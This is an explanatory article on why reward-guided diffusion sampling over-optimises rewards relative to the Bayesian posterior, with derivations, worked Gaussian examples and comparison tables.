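# Why reward-guided sampling from diffusion models over-optimises the reward, and how it differs from sampling the Bayesian posterior

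## How is a diffusion model steered by a reward?

A diffusion model generates data, such as images, sound or protein structures, by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A trained model's outputs resemble its training data, but users often want something narrower, such as an image that people will find attractive or a molecule that binds tightly to a given protein. Reward-guided sampling steers an existing model toward such outputs without changing its weights. The user supplies a reward, a function r(x) that scores a finished output x, and the sampler adds a push toward higher-scoring outputs, called guidance, to each denoising step.

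A developer can also use a reward by fine-tuning the model on it, which requires a training run, or by generating many outputs and keeping the one that scores best. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* that keeping the best of many can be highly inefficient when the reward is hard to optimise. Guidance instead applies the reward while the output is being generated.

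The usual justification for guidance is Bayesian. The pretrained model's distribution p(x) serves as the prior and the reward r(x) as evidence, so the guided sampler should draw from the posterior, which is proportional to p(x) exp(λ r(x)). The reward strength λ sets the weight of the reward relative to the prior.

### Adding noise and removing it

Training starts from clean data that the developer deliberately spoils. A finished output x₀ is a long list of numbers. Dieleman (2023), in *The geometry of diffusion guidance*, gives the example of a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which has 12,288 of them. The training procedure shrinks these numbers a little and adds Gaussian noise ε:

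xₜ = αₜ x₀ + σₜ ε

The time t runs from 0, where the data are clean, to 1, where only noise remains. In the most common design, αₜ falls from 1 to nearly 0 as t increases, while σₜ rises from 0 to nearly 1.

A neural network then learns to predict the noise ε from the noisy state xₜ and the time t, with the squared error as its training loss. Dividing the predicted noise by −σₜ gives the score, ∇ log pₜ(xₜ), where pₜ is the probability density of the noisy data at time t. The score is a vector with one entry for each number in xₜ, and it points in the direction in which this density rises fastest.

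Knowing the score is enough to run the noising backwards. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, describe the noising as a continuous random process:

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

This is a stochastic differential equation (SDE). The drift f pulls the data steadily toward zero in the common design, w is Brownian motion, and g(t) sets how much fresh randomness enters at time t. A theorem that Brian Anderson published in 1982 gives the reverse process:

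dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² ∇ log pₜ(x)] dt + g(t) dw̄

Here time runs from 1 down to 0, and w̄ is again Brownian motion. The developer chooses f and g, so the score is the only unknown. A sampler starts from pure noise and follows this equation in small steps to produce a new output. Each step moves the state along the score and then adds a little fresh noise.

The fresh noise is optional. Song and colleagues derive an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which they call the probability flow ODE, whose solutions have the same density pₜ at every time:

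dx = [f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇ log pₜ(x)] dt

The score term is half as large because the ODE adds no fresh noise to spread the samples out, so less pull is needed to gather them in. All the randomness of an ODE sample comes from its starting noise. Flow models, which learn a deterministic path from noise to data, belong to the same family.

The stochastic and deterministic samplers produce exactly the same distribution only when the scores are perfect and the steps are infinitely small. Song and colleagues ran both for 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, and compared them by Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones (lower is better). With one noise schedule, the stochastic sampler had an FID of 3.24 and the deterministic sampler 3.59. With another, the figures were 4.98 and 15.41. But the deterministic sampler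 can be faster. With a solver that adapts its step size, it needed over 90% fewer network evaluations without a visible loss of quality.

### The average finished output

Halfway through sampling, the state xₜ is a noisy image that could still become many different finished images. The score yields their average directly, through a result known as Tweedie's formula:

E[x₀ | xₜ] = (xₜ + σₜ² ∇ log pₜ(xₜ)) / αₜ

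*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the operation as nudging the noisy observation by a step of size σₜ² in the direction of the score. The proof takes a few lines. The density pₜ(xₜ) is an average, over all clean outputs x₀, of a Gaussian bell centred on αₜ x₀. The gradient of each bell equals the bell itself times (αₜ x₀ − xₜ)/σₜ². Averaging these gradients and dividing by pₜ(xₜ) gives

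∇ log pₜ(xₜ) = (αₜ E[x₀ | xₜ] − xₜ) / σₜ²

which rearranges into the formula. One network evaluation therefore gives a preview of the result at any point in the process.

The preview is an average, so it may not look like any real output. Suppose the data consist of only two values, −1 and +1, equally common. At the noisy state xₜ = 0, both values are equally likely, so Tweedie's formula returns 0, which never occurs in the data. Similarly, Dieleman explains that early in sampling, an image model's prediction is close to the mean of the whole dataset and looks like a very blurry picture, and that it sharpens as the noise decreases.

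### Bayes' rule for scores

Let y stand for whatever the user wants the output to satisfy, for instance the label "corgi". Bayes' rule for the noisy state reads

pₜ(xₜ | y) = pₜ(xₜ) pₜ(y | xₜ) / p(y)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient with respect to xₜ removes p(y), which does not depend on xₜ. What remains is Bayes' rule for scores:

∇ log pₜ(xₜ | y) = ∇ log pₜ(xₜ) + ∇ log pₜ(y | xₜ)

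The left side is the score that a sampler needs to produce corgis. The first term on the right is the pretrained model's score. The second is the guidance term, which points in the direction that makes the noisy state more likely to end as a corgi. Song and colleagues replace the plain score in the reverse SDE with this sum, which gives an exact way to sample from p(x₀ | y).

A reward can be turned into a label by imagining a judge who accepts or rejects each finished output. In *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance*, a tutorial on the Bayesian view of such problems, the judge accepts x₀ with probability exp(λ r(x₀))/M, where M is a constant large enough to keep the probability at or below 1. If the label y is the event "accepted", then the accepted outputs follow exactly the reward-weighted posterior, and M cancels. The tutorial uses the same method for hard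 constraints, classifiers and noisy measurements.

The probability of acceptance from a noisy state is proportional to the look-ahead function

hₜ(xₜ) = E[exp(λ r(x₀)) | xₜ]

which averages exp(λ r) over all the finished outputs that xₜ could still become. The exact guidance term is ∇ log hₜ(xₜ). *Posterior Flows for Diffusion Models* (2026) derives an equivalent form that makes its meaning plainer:

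∇ log hₜ(xₜ) = (αₜ/σₜ²) × (reward-weighted average of x₀ − ordinary average of x₀)

Both averages are over the possible endings of xₜ, and Tweedie's formula gives the ordinary one. Guidance therefore pushes xₜ in the direction from the ordinary average to the one that gives higher-reward endings more weight.

In the two-value example, let the reward be 1 for the value +1 and 0 for −1, with λ = 1. At xₜ = 0, the ordinary average is 0 and the reward-weighted average is (e − 1)/(e + 1), about 0.46. With αₜ = 0.6 and σₜ = 0.8, the guidance term is about 0.43, while the model's own score at that point is zero. Only the reward pushes the sample towards +1, and the push is weak because the posterior still gives −1 a probability of 27%.

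### One guided step

The following pseudocode shows where the guidance term enters. The update in the last line of the loop is the standard stochastic sampler as Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) write it in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, where βₜ is the amount of noise for the current step.

```
x ← pure Gaussian noise                     (t = 1)
repeat for each small step from t = 1 down to t = 0:
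    s ← the model's score at (x, t)
    g ← an estimate of ∇ log hₜ(x)          (guidance term)
    s ← s + γ · g                           (γ = guidance scale)
    x ← (x + βₜ · s) / √(1 − βₜ) + √βₜ · fresh noise
return x                                    (no fresh noise in the last step)
```

With γ = 0 this is ordinary sampling. Bayes' rule corresponds to γ = 1, but most users set γ higher. An ODE sampler adds no fresh noise and halves the coefficient of s.

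Adding a gradient to the step approximates multiplying the model's distribution over the next state by the classifier's probability. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) explains why. The model's distribution is a narrow Gaussian, and across so small a region the logarithm of the classifier's probability is nearly linear. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function gives a Gaussian of the same width, with its centre shifted along the gradient. The approximation improves as the steps get smaller.

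### Where guidance came from

In 2020, Song and colleagues used a classifier to steer a model toward chosen classes of CIFAR-10 images, and used the same equation to fill in missing parts of images and colour grey ones. Dhariwal and Nichol scaled the idea up and named it classifier guidance. They trained a classifier on noisy images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so that it could recognise a class at any noise level, and used the gradient of its log-probability as the guidance term. Generative adversarial networks, the leading image generators of the time, had a setting that reduced variety to improve individual images. Dhariwal and Nichol wanted to give diffusion models a similar setting, not to do Bayesian inference, and they did so by multiplying the classifier's gradient by a scale.

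A classifier for noisy images is an extra network to train, and its gradient is an awkward thing to follow. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, observed that stepping along it resembles an adversarial attack, in which small changes to an image fool a classifier without changing what a person sees. They asked whether classifier guidance scored well on quality metrics, which themselves rely on image classifiers, for just that reason. Their alternative, classifier-free guidance, trains one diffusion model with class labels and hides the label in a random share of the training examples. The same network can then compute a score with the label and a score without it. By Bayes' rule the difference between the two is the gradient of an implied classifier, so the guided score is

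score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

Here γ = 1 gives back the plain conditional model. Each step requires two network evaluations, and the method only works with conditions the model was trained on, so it cannot take on a new reward afterwards. It still became the dominant method for conditional generation. Its images are better than those guided by a separate classifier. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), this is because a classifier can ignore most of a picture and still predict the label, whereas a conditional diffusion model has to account for the whole picture.

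Another approach came from inverse problems in science and engineering, where someone has an indirect and noisy measurement y = F(x₀) + noise and wants to recover x₀, as when sharpening a blurred photograph. The rule F is known, but it applies to finished images, not to noisy states. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems*, addressed this with Tweedie's formula. Their method, diffusion posterior sampling, uses the formula to compute the average finished output at each step, checks how well that output would explain the measurement, and takes the gradient of that fit with respect to xₜ. This requires differentiating through the diffusion network, as *Solving Diffusion Inverse Problems with Restart Posterior Sampling* (2025) points out, but it doesn't require training a second network. The method handles nonlinear measurements,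 such as recovering an image from the magnitudes of its Fourier transform, and both Gaussian and Poisson noise. It also works with an ordinary classifier or any other differentiable reward in place of the measurement, and much of today's reward guidance descends from it. The method is approximate because it uses one average output in place of all the possible finished outputs.

### What people use as a reward

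For images, the reward is often a network trained to predict human judgements. Uehara and colleagues use the LAION Aesthetic Predictor, which rates how attractive an image looks. Other rewards measure how well an image matches its text prompt, or whether it follows a given style or composition.

In molecular design, the rewards are physical properties. Uehara and colleagues list binding affinity, stability and solubility among the common aims for proteins. Ideally the reward comes from laboratory measurements, but such datasets are often small, so researchers also use the outputs of structure predictors such as AlphaFold 3 or physics-based programs such as Rosetta and AutoDock. Many of these programs have no usable gradient, so the form of guidance above needs a differentiable substitute. Otherwise, the sampler can use the reward only to choose among candidate states.

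When the task is to explain a measurement, the reward is the log-probability of the data given the output. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_y, this is −‖y − F(x)‖²/(2σ_y²), up to a constant. *Solving Inverse Problems via Diffusion-Based Priors* (2025) lists such problems in fluid dynamics, geophysics, medical imaging and microscopy, and *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (2025) adds data assimilation, the merging of observations into a running simulation. *Diffusion Graph Posterior Sampling for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2026) applies diffusion posterior sampling to electrical impedance tomography, a medical imaging method that reconstructs the conductivity inside a body from voltages at its surface. Here it matters whether the samples come from the Bayesian posterior, because their spread is supposed to show how uncertain the reconstruction is.

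### A puzzle

If the guidance term is exact, γ is 1 and the steps are small enough, the outputs of a good model should follow the posterior. But when Dhariwal and Nichol first tried guidance with γ = 1, on an ImageNet model trained without labels, the classifier assigned the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended classes, yet inspection showed that the images did not depict those classes. On images of 256 by 256 pixels, guidance worsened FID from 26.2 to 33.0, while a separate model trained with labels scored 10.9 without guidance. With an exact guidance term, the guided model and the labelled model would have sampled from nearly the same distributions, and their scores should have been close.

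Raising the scale to 10 produced recognisable corgis. The classifier's probabilities rose to nearly 100% and FID improved to 12.0. Recall, the share of real images that fall within the range the model generates, dropped from 0.63 without guidance to 0.44.

Classifier-free guidance has no separate classifier to exploit, but its outputs also drift. On 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet images, Ho and Salimans got their best FID, 1.55, with a scale of only 1.1. At a scale of 5, the FID worsened to 26.2, even though the Inception score, which is higher for images that a classifier recognises with confidence, was almost five times that of the unguided model. Samples within a class became more alike, and larger images had saturated colours under strong guidance. Dieleman warns that when guidance uses a separate classifier, too high a scale produces distorted, low-quality samples and, in the worst case, images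 that maximise the probability of a class without looking like it.

Some loss of variety is expected, since any posterior favours some outputs over others. But Bayes' rule for scores gives no reason to expect the garish colours, and images that satisfy a classifier without showing the class should be rare under a prior learned from photographs. In December 2025, Jiao and colleagues still listed as an open question which distribution classifier-free guidance samples from.

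## What is the posterior, and how does it differ from the highest-reward output?

On the Bayesian account, reward-guided sampling has a definite target, the posterior, and a guided model has gone too far only if it has gone further than the posterior does. With its normalising constant Z, the posterior is

p*(x) = p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z

Z is the average of exp(λ r(x)) over the pretrained model's outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this kind of reweighting tilting, and many papers call the result the reward-tilted distribution. Comparing two outputs x and x′ removes Z:

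p*(x) / p*(x′) = [p(x) / p(x′)] × exp(λ (r(x) − r(x′)))

Every additional unit of reward multiplies an output's odds by e^λ. Adding the same constant to all rewards changes nothing.

Suppose a model can produce only three pictures: a plain one 90% of the time, a good one 9% of the time and a superb one 1% of the time, with rewards of 0, 2 and 4. With λ = 1, the posterior probabilities are 42.6%, 31.5% and 25.9%. The superb picture is 26 times as common as before, but the plain one is still the most common. With λ = 3, the superb picture makes up 98% of the outputs.

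### Two derivations

Bayes' rule makes the probability of x after an observation y proportional to p(x) p(y | x), where the likelihood p(y | x) is the probability of observing y if the output is x. Setting the likelihood to exp(λ r(x)) gives the formula above. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives an example from language models. If r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a text x is inoffensive, and λ = 1, then exp(λ r(x)) is that probability and the posterior is the distribution of the model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Interpreting exp(λ r(x)) as a probability requires a reward that is never positive, or else a rescaling like that of the imaginary judge described earlier.

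The same distribution solves an optimisation problem in which no observation appears. Let a developer choose any new distribution q so as to maximise

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the average reward under q. The second is a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, where KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over outputs drawn from q. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. (Many papers write the coefficient 1/λ as α or β.)

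To find the best q, take the logarithm of the posterior's definition and rearrange it:

λ r(x) = log p*(x) − log p(x) + log Z

Substituting this into J(q) cancels log p(x) and leaves

λ J(q) = log Z − KL(q ‖ p*)

Since log Z does not depend on q, J is largest when KL(q ‖ p*) is zero, which happens only when q is the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains this proof. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, reach the same result by solving for the best ratio q(x)/p(x) at each x.

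The result has a useful consequence. No q can have a higher J than the posterior, so for every q

KL(q ‖ p) − KL(p* ‖ p) ≥ λ × (average reward under q − average reward under p*)

A sampler that collects more average reward than the posterior must therefore be further from the pretrained model, by at least λ nats of KL divergence for each extra unit of reward. This gives over-optimisation a precise meaning, because the posterior sets both how much average reward a sampler should collect and how far it should move from the pretrained model to collect it.

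### An example with an exact answer

Take a model whose outputs are single numbers with the standard normal distribution N(0, 1), and let the reward be −(x − a)², which is highest at x = a. Dandapanthula and Boffi analyse Gaussian models with this kind of reward because the posterior has a simple formula. Up to constants, the logarithm of p(x) exp(λ r(x)) is

−x²/2 − λ(x − a)² = −½ (1 + 2λ) (x − m)² + constant, where m = 2λa/(1 + 2λ)

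The posterior is therefore a Gaussian with mean 2λa/(1 + 2λ) and variance 1/(1 + 2λ). At λ = 1 the mean is 0.67a and the variance is 0.33. At λ = 5 they are 0.91a and 0.09. The table below gives the figures for a = 3.

| λ | Mean | Standard deviation | Average reward | KL from the pretrained model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.58 | −1.33 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 2.73 | 0.30 | −0.17 | 4.46 |
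| → ∞ | → 3 | → 0 | → 0 | → ∞ |

At λ = 0, the reward has no effect and the posterior is the pretrained model. As λ rises, the posterior mean approaches a but never reaches it. The gains in reward also diminish. Raising λ from 0 to 1 adds 8.7 to the average reward, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds only about 1.2, even though both steps increase the KL divergence by much the same amount.

At λ = 5, even a perfect sampler's outputs have 91% less variance than the model's, so we have to compare any loss of variety with the loss expected under the posterior. The usual approximate samplers get both the mean and the variance wrong in this example.

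As λ goes to infinity, the posterior concentrates on the highest-reward outputs the model can produce, and there may be many of these. The textbook *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) works out the case of a measurement whose noise shrinks to zero, which is equivalent to letting λ grow. Suppose the unknown consists of two numbers, each with prior N(0, 1), and the instrument measures only the first. In the limit, the posterior fixes the first number at the measured value, but the second keeps its entire prior variance. All values of the second number fit the data equally well, so they have the same reward, and the prior alone determines how often each occurs.

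### Four aims

People who guide a model by a reward may have different aims. For the three pictures, with λ = 1 and a suitable limit on rarity, four common ones lead to four different results.

| Aim | Definition | Result with the three pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sample the posterior | Draw x with probability p*(x) | All three, at 42.6%, 31.5% and 25.9% |
| Find the posterior's peak | The x with the highest p*(x) | Always the plain picture |
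| Maximise reward near the prior | The highest reward within some limit on departure from the model | Always the good picture, if the limit excludes anything the model produces less than 5% of the time |
| Maximise reward alone | The x with the highest r(x) | Always the superb picture |

Maximising reward near the prior is the vaguest of these, because the answer depends on how one measures nearness. With a KL penalty and no restriction on the distribution q, the solution is the posterior, as derived above. In practice the search is usually narrower. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (Kim, Gouk and Hospedales, 2025) starts from the KL-penalised objective, but its method adjusts a text embedding for one image at a time and keeps the highest-scoring of several candidates at each denoising step. This is a reasonable way to get a good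 image that still looks natural, but it gives no reason to expect images to appear with their posterior frequencies.

Diffusion posterior sampling may not sample the posterior, despite its name. Kim and colleagues divide earlier methods into those for sampling the posterior and those for maximising it, and they put diffusion posterior sampling in the second group. *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) likewise reports that the method's samples covered only one of the two modes in a toy problem.

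### Why the peak is untypical

Statisticians call the peak of the posterior the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, the peak coincides with the mean, and most samples fall close to it. In high dimensions, samples almost never come near the peak, so it is not generally the most representative output.

Consider d independent numbers, each drawn from N(0, 1). The density is highest where all of them are zero. The squared distance from that point is the sum of d squares, each of which averages 1, so a typical sample lies about √d away. The density falls with distance from the peak, but the amount of space at a given distance grows so fast that nearly all the probability is far from it. *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* gives the chance that a sample lies within 5 of the peak as 99.5% in 10 dimensions, 0.12% in 50, and about one in 10¹⁵ in 100.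 In 1,000 dimensions, 90% of samples lie between 30.3 and 32.8 from the peak. The density at the peak is then roughly e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at a typical sample.

Suppose the Gaussian example has 12,288 dimensions, as many as a small colour image. At λ = 5, the posterior has a standard deviation of only 0.30 in each direction, but its samples lie about 33 from the peak, or 111 standard deviations.

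The densest regions of real image models are as unrepresentative of typical samples as those of a Gaussian. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that stops adding fresh noise partway through and then steers toward high density. It produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on when the switch happened, although the training data contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10, they compared its outputs with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and no ordinary sample had a higher likelihood. Blurring photographs of faces always raised the likelihood that the model assigned to them, and more blur raised it further. Across 1,344 such images, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how small the image's compressed file was, a measure of how little information the image contained.

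The sampler finds the exact peak only for Gaussian data, so the true peaks might look different. The experiments also used the pretrained model without a reward. But if a reward scored sharp and blurred pictures almost equally, the blurred ones would still have higher posterior density, so maximising that density would favour them.

The highest peak of a posterior can also lie in a mode that holds little of the probability. In the textbook's example, a posterior has 10% of its probability in a narrow Gaussian around 0, with standard deviation 0.1, and 90% in a broad one around 10, with standard deviation 3. The density at 0 is more than three times that at 10, so the MAP estimate is close to 0, even though nine samples in ten come from the broad Gaussian.

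The case for MAP is strongest in reconstruction, where a user often needs one good answer. *Local MAP Sampling for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg, 2025) notes that MAP has long been a standard objective in medical imaging and geophysics. Its method replaces the average finished output at each denoising step with the most probable one, given the noisy state and the measurement. The method gave the best result in 43 of 60 image-restoration comparisons. On three linear scattering problems, it improved the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure based on squared error, by more than 1.5 decibels.

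These results support using the method for image reconstruction, but they cannot show that its outputs follow the posterior. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the posterior mean, which is generally neither a typical sample nor the peak. Zhang and colleagues say that their method generally neither samples the posterior nor finds its overall peak. It agrees with posterior sampling when the distribution of finished outputs, given the noisy state and the measurement, is Gaussian.

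### When λ is given and when it is chosen

When a measurement has known noise, the reward is a log-likelihood, and the noise level fixes λ. In the Gaussian example, a reward of −(x − a)² with λ = 1 is, up to a constant, the log-likelihood for an instrument that reads a with a noise variance of 1/2. Raising λ to 5 is equivalent to assuming a noise variance of 0.1. An analyst who did this without a better instrument would report a posterior standard deviation of 0.30, when the data support 0.58.

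A classifier is an intermediate case. If it gives the correct probability of a label y for every finished output, then using its log-probability as the reward with λ = 1 yields exactly p(x | y). But a classifier usually learns its probabilities from examples, so the result is only as accurate as those probabilities. Uehara and colleagues distinguish both cases from what they call alignment, where the reward is typically a regressor, a model that predicts a number such as binding affinity. They add that the literature often mixes the three.

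When the reward is an aesthetic score, there is no particular reason to set λ = 1. If a developer rescales the score from 10 points to 100, λ must fall by a factor of ten to keep the posterior the same. Even on a fixed scale, no observation determines how much naturalness a user should give up for one more point of beauty. The formula therefore defines a family of posteriors, one for each λ, and a claim to have sampled "the" posterior is incomplete without the value of λ.

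The choice matters for safety because, at any finite λ, sampling the posterior makes forbidden outputs rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are forbidden, and the reward is −1 for these and 0 for the rest. At λ = 5, a perfect posterior sampler still produces a forbidden output about once in 15,000 attempts. A developer who wants none needs a different target. For a dialogue system that must never swear, Korbak and colleagues describe a target that gives zero probability to every text containing a curse and keeps the relative frequencies of all other texts unchanged. With the same kind of reward, the posterior approaches this target as λ goes to infinity.

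In statistics, moving between members of the family is called tempering. Geyfman, Draxler and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference*, define the tempered posterior as p(x) p(y | x)^λ, which raises the likelihood of each finished output to a power. They write the power as γ, the usual symbol for the guidance scale. Tempering changes the target distribution, regardless of the sampler. The guidance scale multiplies a term inside the sampler at noisy states, and generally does not have the same effect.

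### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference

The KL derivation also links guidance to language model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's preferences between texts, then fine-tune a language model to score well on it, usually with a KL penalty for departing from the original model. Korbak and colleagues argue that this procedure is better understood as Bayesian inference.

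They first consider the objective without the penalty. Its optimum puts all probability on the single highest-reward text, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and stress that neither poor exploration nor a flawed reward causes it. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a language model that could produce only one text.

With the penalty, the optimum is the posterior, and training searches for the network whose distribution is closest to it in KL divergence. This is called variational inference. The paper classifies guidance under the other main family of inference methods, which draw samples from the posterior without first fitting a new model to it. The paper is about text, but the algebra also applies to images or molecules.

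They also claim that the recipe works because of the penalty rather than reward maximisation. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning leads to repetitive and less fluent text. Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a KL divergence from a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, obtains comparable results.

They raise the objection that in tasks such as translation or summarisation, a user may care only about the single best output. They reply that a full distribution also provides a measure of uncertainty, and that the single most probable output of a language model is often poor. They also concede that the Bayesian view does not yet explain the experimental finding that average reward during training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and that it offers little guidance on choosing settings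 such as λ.

The equivalence applies only to the optimum of the objective, so a network that cannot represent the posterior, or that stops training early, ends up with a different distribution. When the reward expresses taste, the "evidence" is hypothetical, so calling the result a posterior does not show that its λ is the right one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on AI alignment, adopts the Bayesian reading and makes the role of λ explicit. It treats a strong KL penalty as a modest update of the pretrained model, and a weak one as an update on evidence taken to be almost certain.

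### Missing the posterior and having the wrong reward

Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian view to separate two tasks. Modelling means defining the target distribution, including the reward and λ, and inference means producing outputs that follow it. A guided model can fail at either task while succeeding at the other.

In the three-picture example with λ = 1, the superb picture has a posterior probability of 25.9%. If a sampler produces it 60% of the time, it is not sampling from the posterior, even if the picture fully deserves its score. Suppose instead that the sampler produces it exactly 25.9% of the time, but the picture is really a smear of colour that the scoring network rates too highly. Then the sampler is working correctly and the reward is wrong. A more accurate sampler would fix only the first problem.

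Papers often use the same words for errors in the sampler and flaws in the reward. Dandapanthula and Boffi apply the term "reward hacking" to samplers that overshoot the posterior even when the reward is a simple, correct quadratic. Kim and colleagues use it for images that raise their reward through meaningless noise patterns while other measures of quality fall. It is clearer to reserve "over-optimisation" for a sampler that overshoots its stated target and "proxy error" for a reward that fails to measure what people want. In the Gaussian example the reward is correct by definition, so any departure from a mean of 2λa/(1 + 2λ) and a variance of 1/(1 + 2λ) comes from the sampler.

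## Why do the usual approximations overshoot the reward?

Exact guidance follows the gradient of log hₜ, where the look-ahead function hₜ(xₜ) is the average of exp(λ r) over all the finished outputs that the noisy state xₜ could still become. Tweedie's formula gives the mean of these outputs from one network evaluation. But hₜ depends on their whole distribution and can't be computed directly from a pretrained model.

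A sampler could estimate hₜ by simulation. From xₜ, it would finish the denoising many times with fresh noise, score each result and average exp(λ r). In a run of 100 denoising steps, simulating one ending at every step takes about 5,000 extra network evaluations, and simulating 100 endings at every step takes about 500,000. The sampler also needs the gradient of the estimate with respect to xₜ, which usually means differentiating through every simulation. A large λ makes hₜ even harder to estimate, because a few rare endings with high rewards dominate the average, and the estimate is poor unless the simulations include them. Most practical methods therefore use a substitute for hₜ that takes less computation.

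### Scoring the average ending

Diffusion posterior sampling computes the average ending x̂ = E[x₀ | xₜ] and assumes that

hₜ(xₜ) ≈ exp(λ r(x̂))

Geyfman and colleagues describe this as taking "the cost of the mean, instead of the mean of the cost". The approximation is reasonable late in sampling, when the possible final samples are so similar that the reward is nearly linear across them. But early in sampling, the mean x̂ may be something the model never produces.

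When the data again consist only of −1 and +1, and the reward is r(x) = x², both values have a reward of 1, so the exact guidance is zero everywhere. But at xₜ = 0.5, with αₜ = 0.6 and σₜ = 0.8, the average ending is 0.44, and its reward is only 0.19. The approximation therefore produces a guidance term of 0.66, which pushes the state outward even though both possible endings have the same reward.

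Geyfman and colleagues prove that this approximation gets hₜ wrong at some noise levels unless the likelihood, here f(x) = exp(λ r(x)), is constant. They assume that f has two derivatives and that the prior density has no jumps. In one dimension, the proof expands hₜ around the average ending at low noise:

hₜ(xₜ) = f(x̂) + ½ v f″(x̂) + smaller terms

where v is the variance of the endings. The approximation keeps only f(x̂), so it can be exact only if f″ is zero everywhere, which makes f a straight line. A likelihood is never negative, and a straight line that never goes below zero is flat.

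The theorem is about the value of hₜ, but a sampler uses only the gradient of log hₜ. An estimate that was wrong by the same factor at every xₜ would still give the sampler the correct gradient. So we can't infer from the theorem how far the outputs end up from the posterior, or in which direction.

### Putting a Gaussian around the average

Other methods allow for some uncertainty about the ending. According to Geyfman and colleagues, pseudoinverse-guided diffusion replaces the true distribution of endings with a Gaussian centred on x̂, usually with variance σₜ²/(αₜ² + σₜ²). Loss-guided diffusion averages exp(λ r) over samples from the same Gaussian. More samples make this average more precise, but it converges to the wrong value unless the Gaussian matches the true distribution.

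The variance in the formula is correct when the model's outputs follow a standard normal distribution. Geyfman and colleagues state that for any other prior the approximation is biased at every intermediate noise level, unless the likelihood is constant. This is slightly too strong, because the approximation is also exact when the outputs follow N(5, 1), for example, since the endings are still Gaussian with the same variance. Such exceptions help little with images, whose possible endings are far from Gaussian early in sampling.

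### Averaging over a few sampled endings

The plug-in estimate uses k endings drawn from their true distribution given xₜ:

ĥₜ(xₜ) = (1/k) × [exp(λ r(x₀⁽¹⁾)) + … + exp(λ r(x₀⁽ᵏ⁾))]

Recent methods speed up these draws. GLASS flows turn fresh noise into an ending by solving a short ODE, and Diamond maps use a specially trained network that needs one or a few steps. Unlike the two approximations above, the plug-in estimate converges to hₜ as k grows. In practice, k is small because each extra ending takes time to draw.

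For any k, the average of ĥₜ over repeated draws equals hₜ. *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bias comes from taking the logarithm. The average of log ĥₜ is lower than log hₜ, and the gap generally varies between noisy states, so the gradient is biased too. Smaller denoising steps don't remove this bias. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that as the steps shrink, the random errors of successive estimates cancel out and the sampler follows the average estimated gradient, which is still biased.

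When k = 1, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves λ r(x₀⁽¹⁾), so on average the sampler follows the gradient of the expected reward E[r(x₀) | xₜ]. Takakura and colleagues deliberately use this gradient to raise the average reward. It suits that purpose, but following it generally doesn't produce samples from the posterior.

### What happens in the Gaussian example

Return to the model whose outputs follow N(0, 1), with the reward −(x − a)². Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that a deterministic sampler guided by the k = 1 estimate produces, in place of the posterior, a Gaussian with

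mean = √(πλ) e^(−λ) erfi(√λ) × a

variance = e^(−2λ)

where erfi(z) is 2/√π times the integral of exp(u²) from 0 to z. At λ = 1, the mean is 1.08a and the variance 0.135, compared with 0.67a and 0.333 for the posterior. At λ = 5, the mean is 1.16a and the variance 0.00005, compared with 0.91a and 0.091.

Diffusion posterior sampling gives the same result in this example. The expected reward from xₜ is −(x̂ − a)² − v. Since v is the same for every xₜ, the expected reward has the same gradient as the reward of the average ending.

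Dandapanthula and Boffi analyse a deterministic sampler. With the same guidance term, the reverse SDE, which adds fresh noise at every step, produces samples with mean (1 − e^(−2λ))a and variance (1 − e^(−4λ))/(4λ). The table compares the results for a = 3.

| λ | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Average reward | KL from the pretrained model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posterior | 2.00 | 0.58 | −1.33 | 2.22 |
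| 1 | Approximate guidance, deterministic | 3.23 | 0.37 | −0.19 | 5.78 |
| 1 | Approximate guidance, stochastic | 2.59 | 0.50 | −0.41 | 3.69 |
| 5 | Posterior | 2.73 | 0.30 | −0.17 | 4.46 |
| 5 | Approximate guidance, deterministic | 3.47 | 0.007 | −0.22 | 10.52 |
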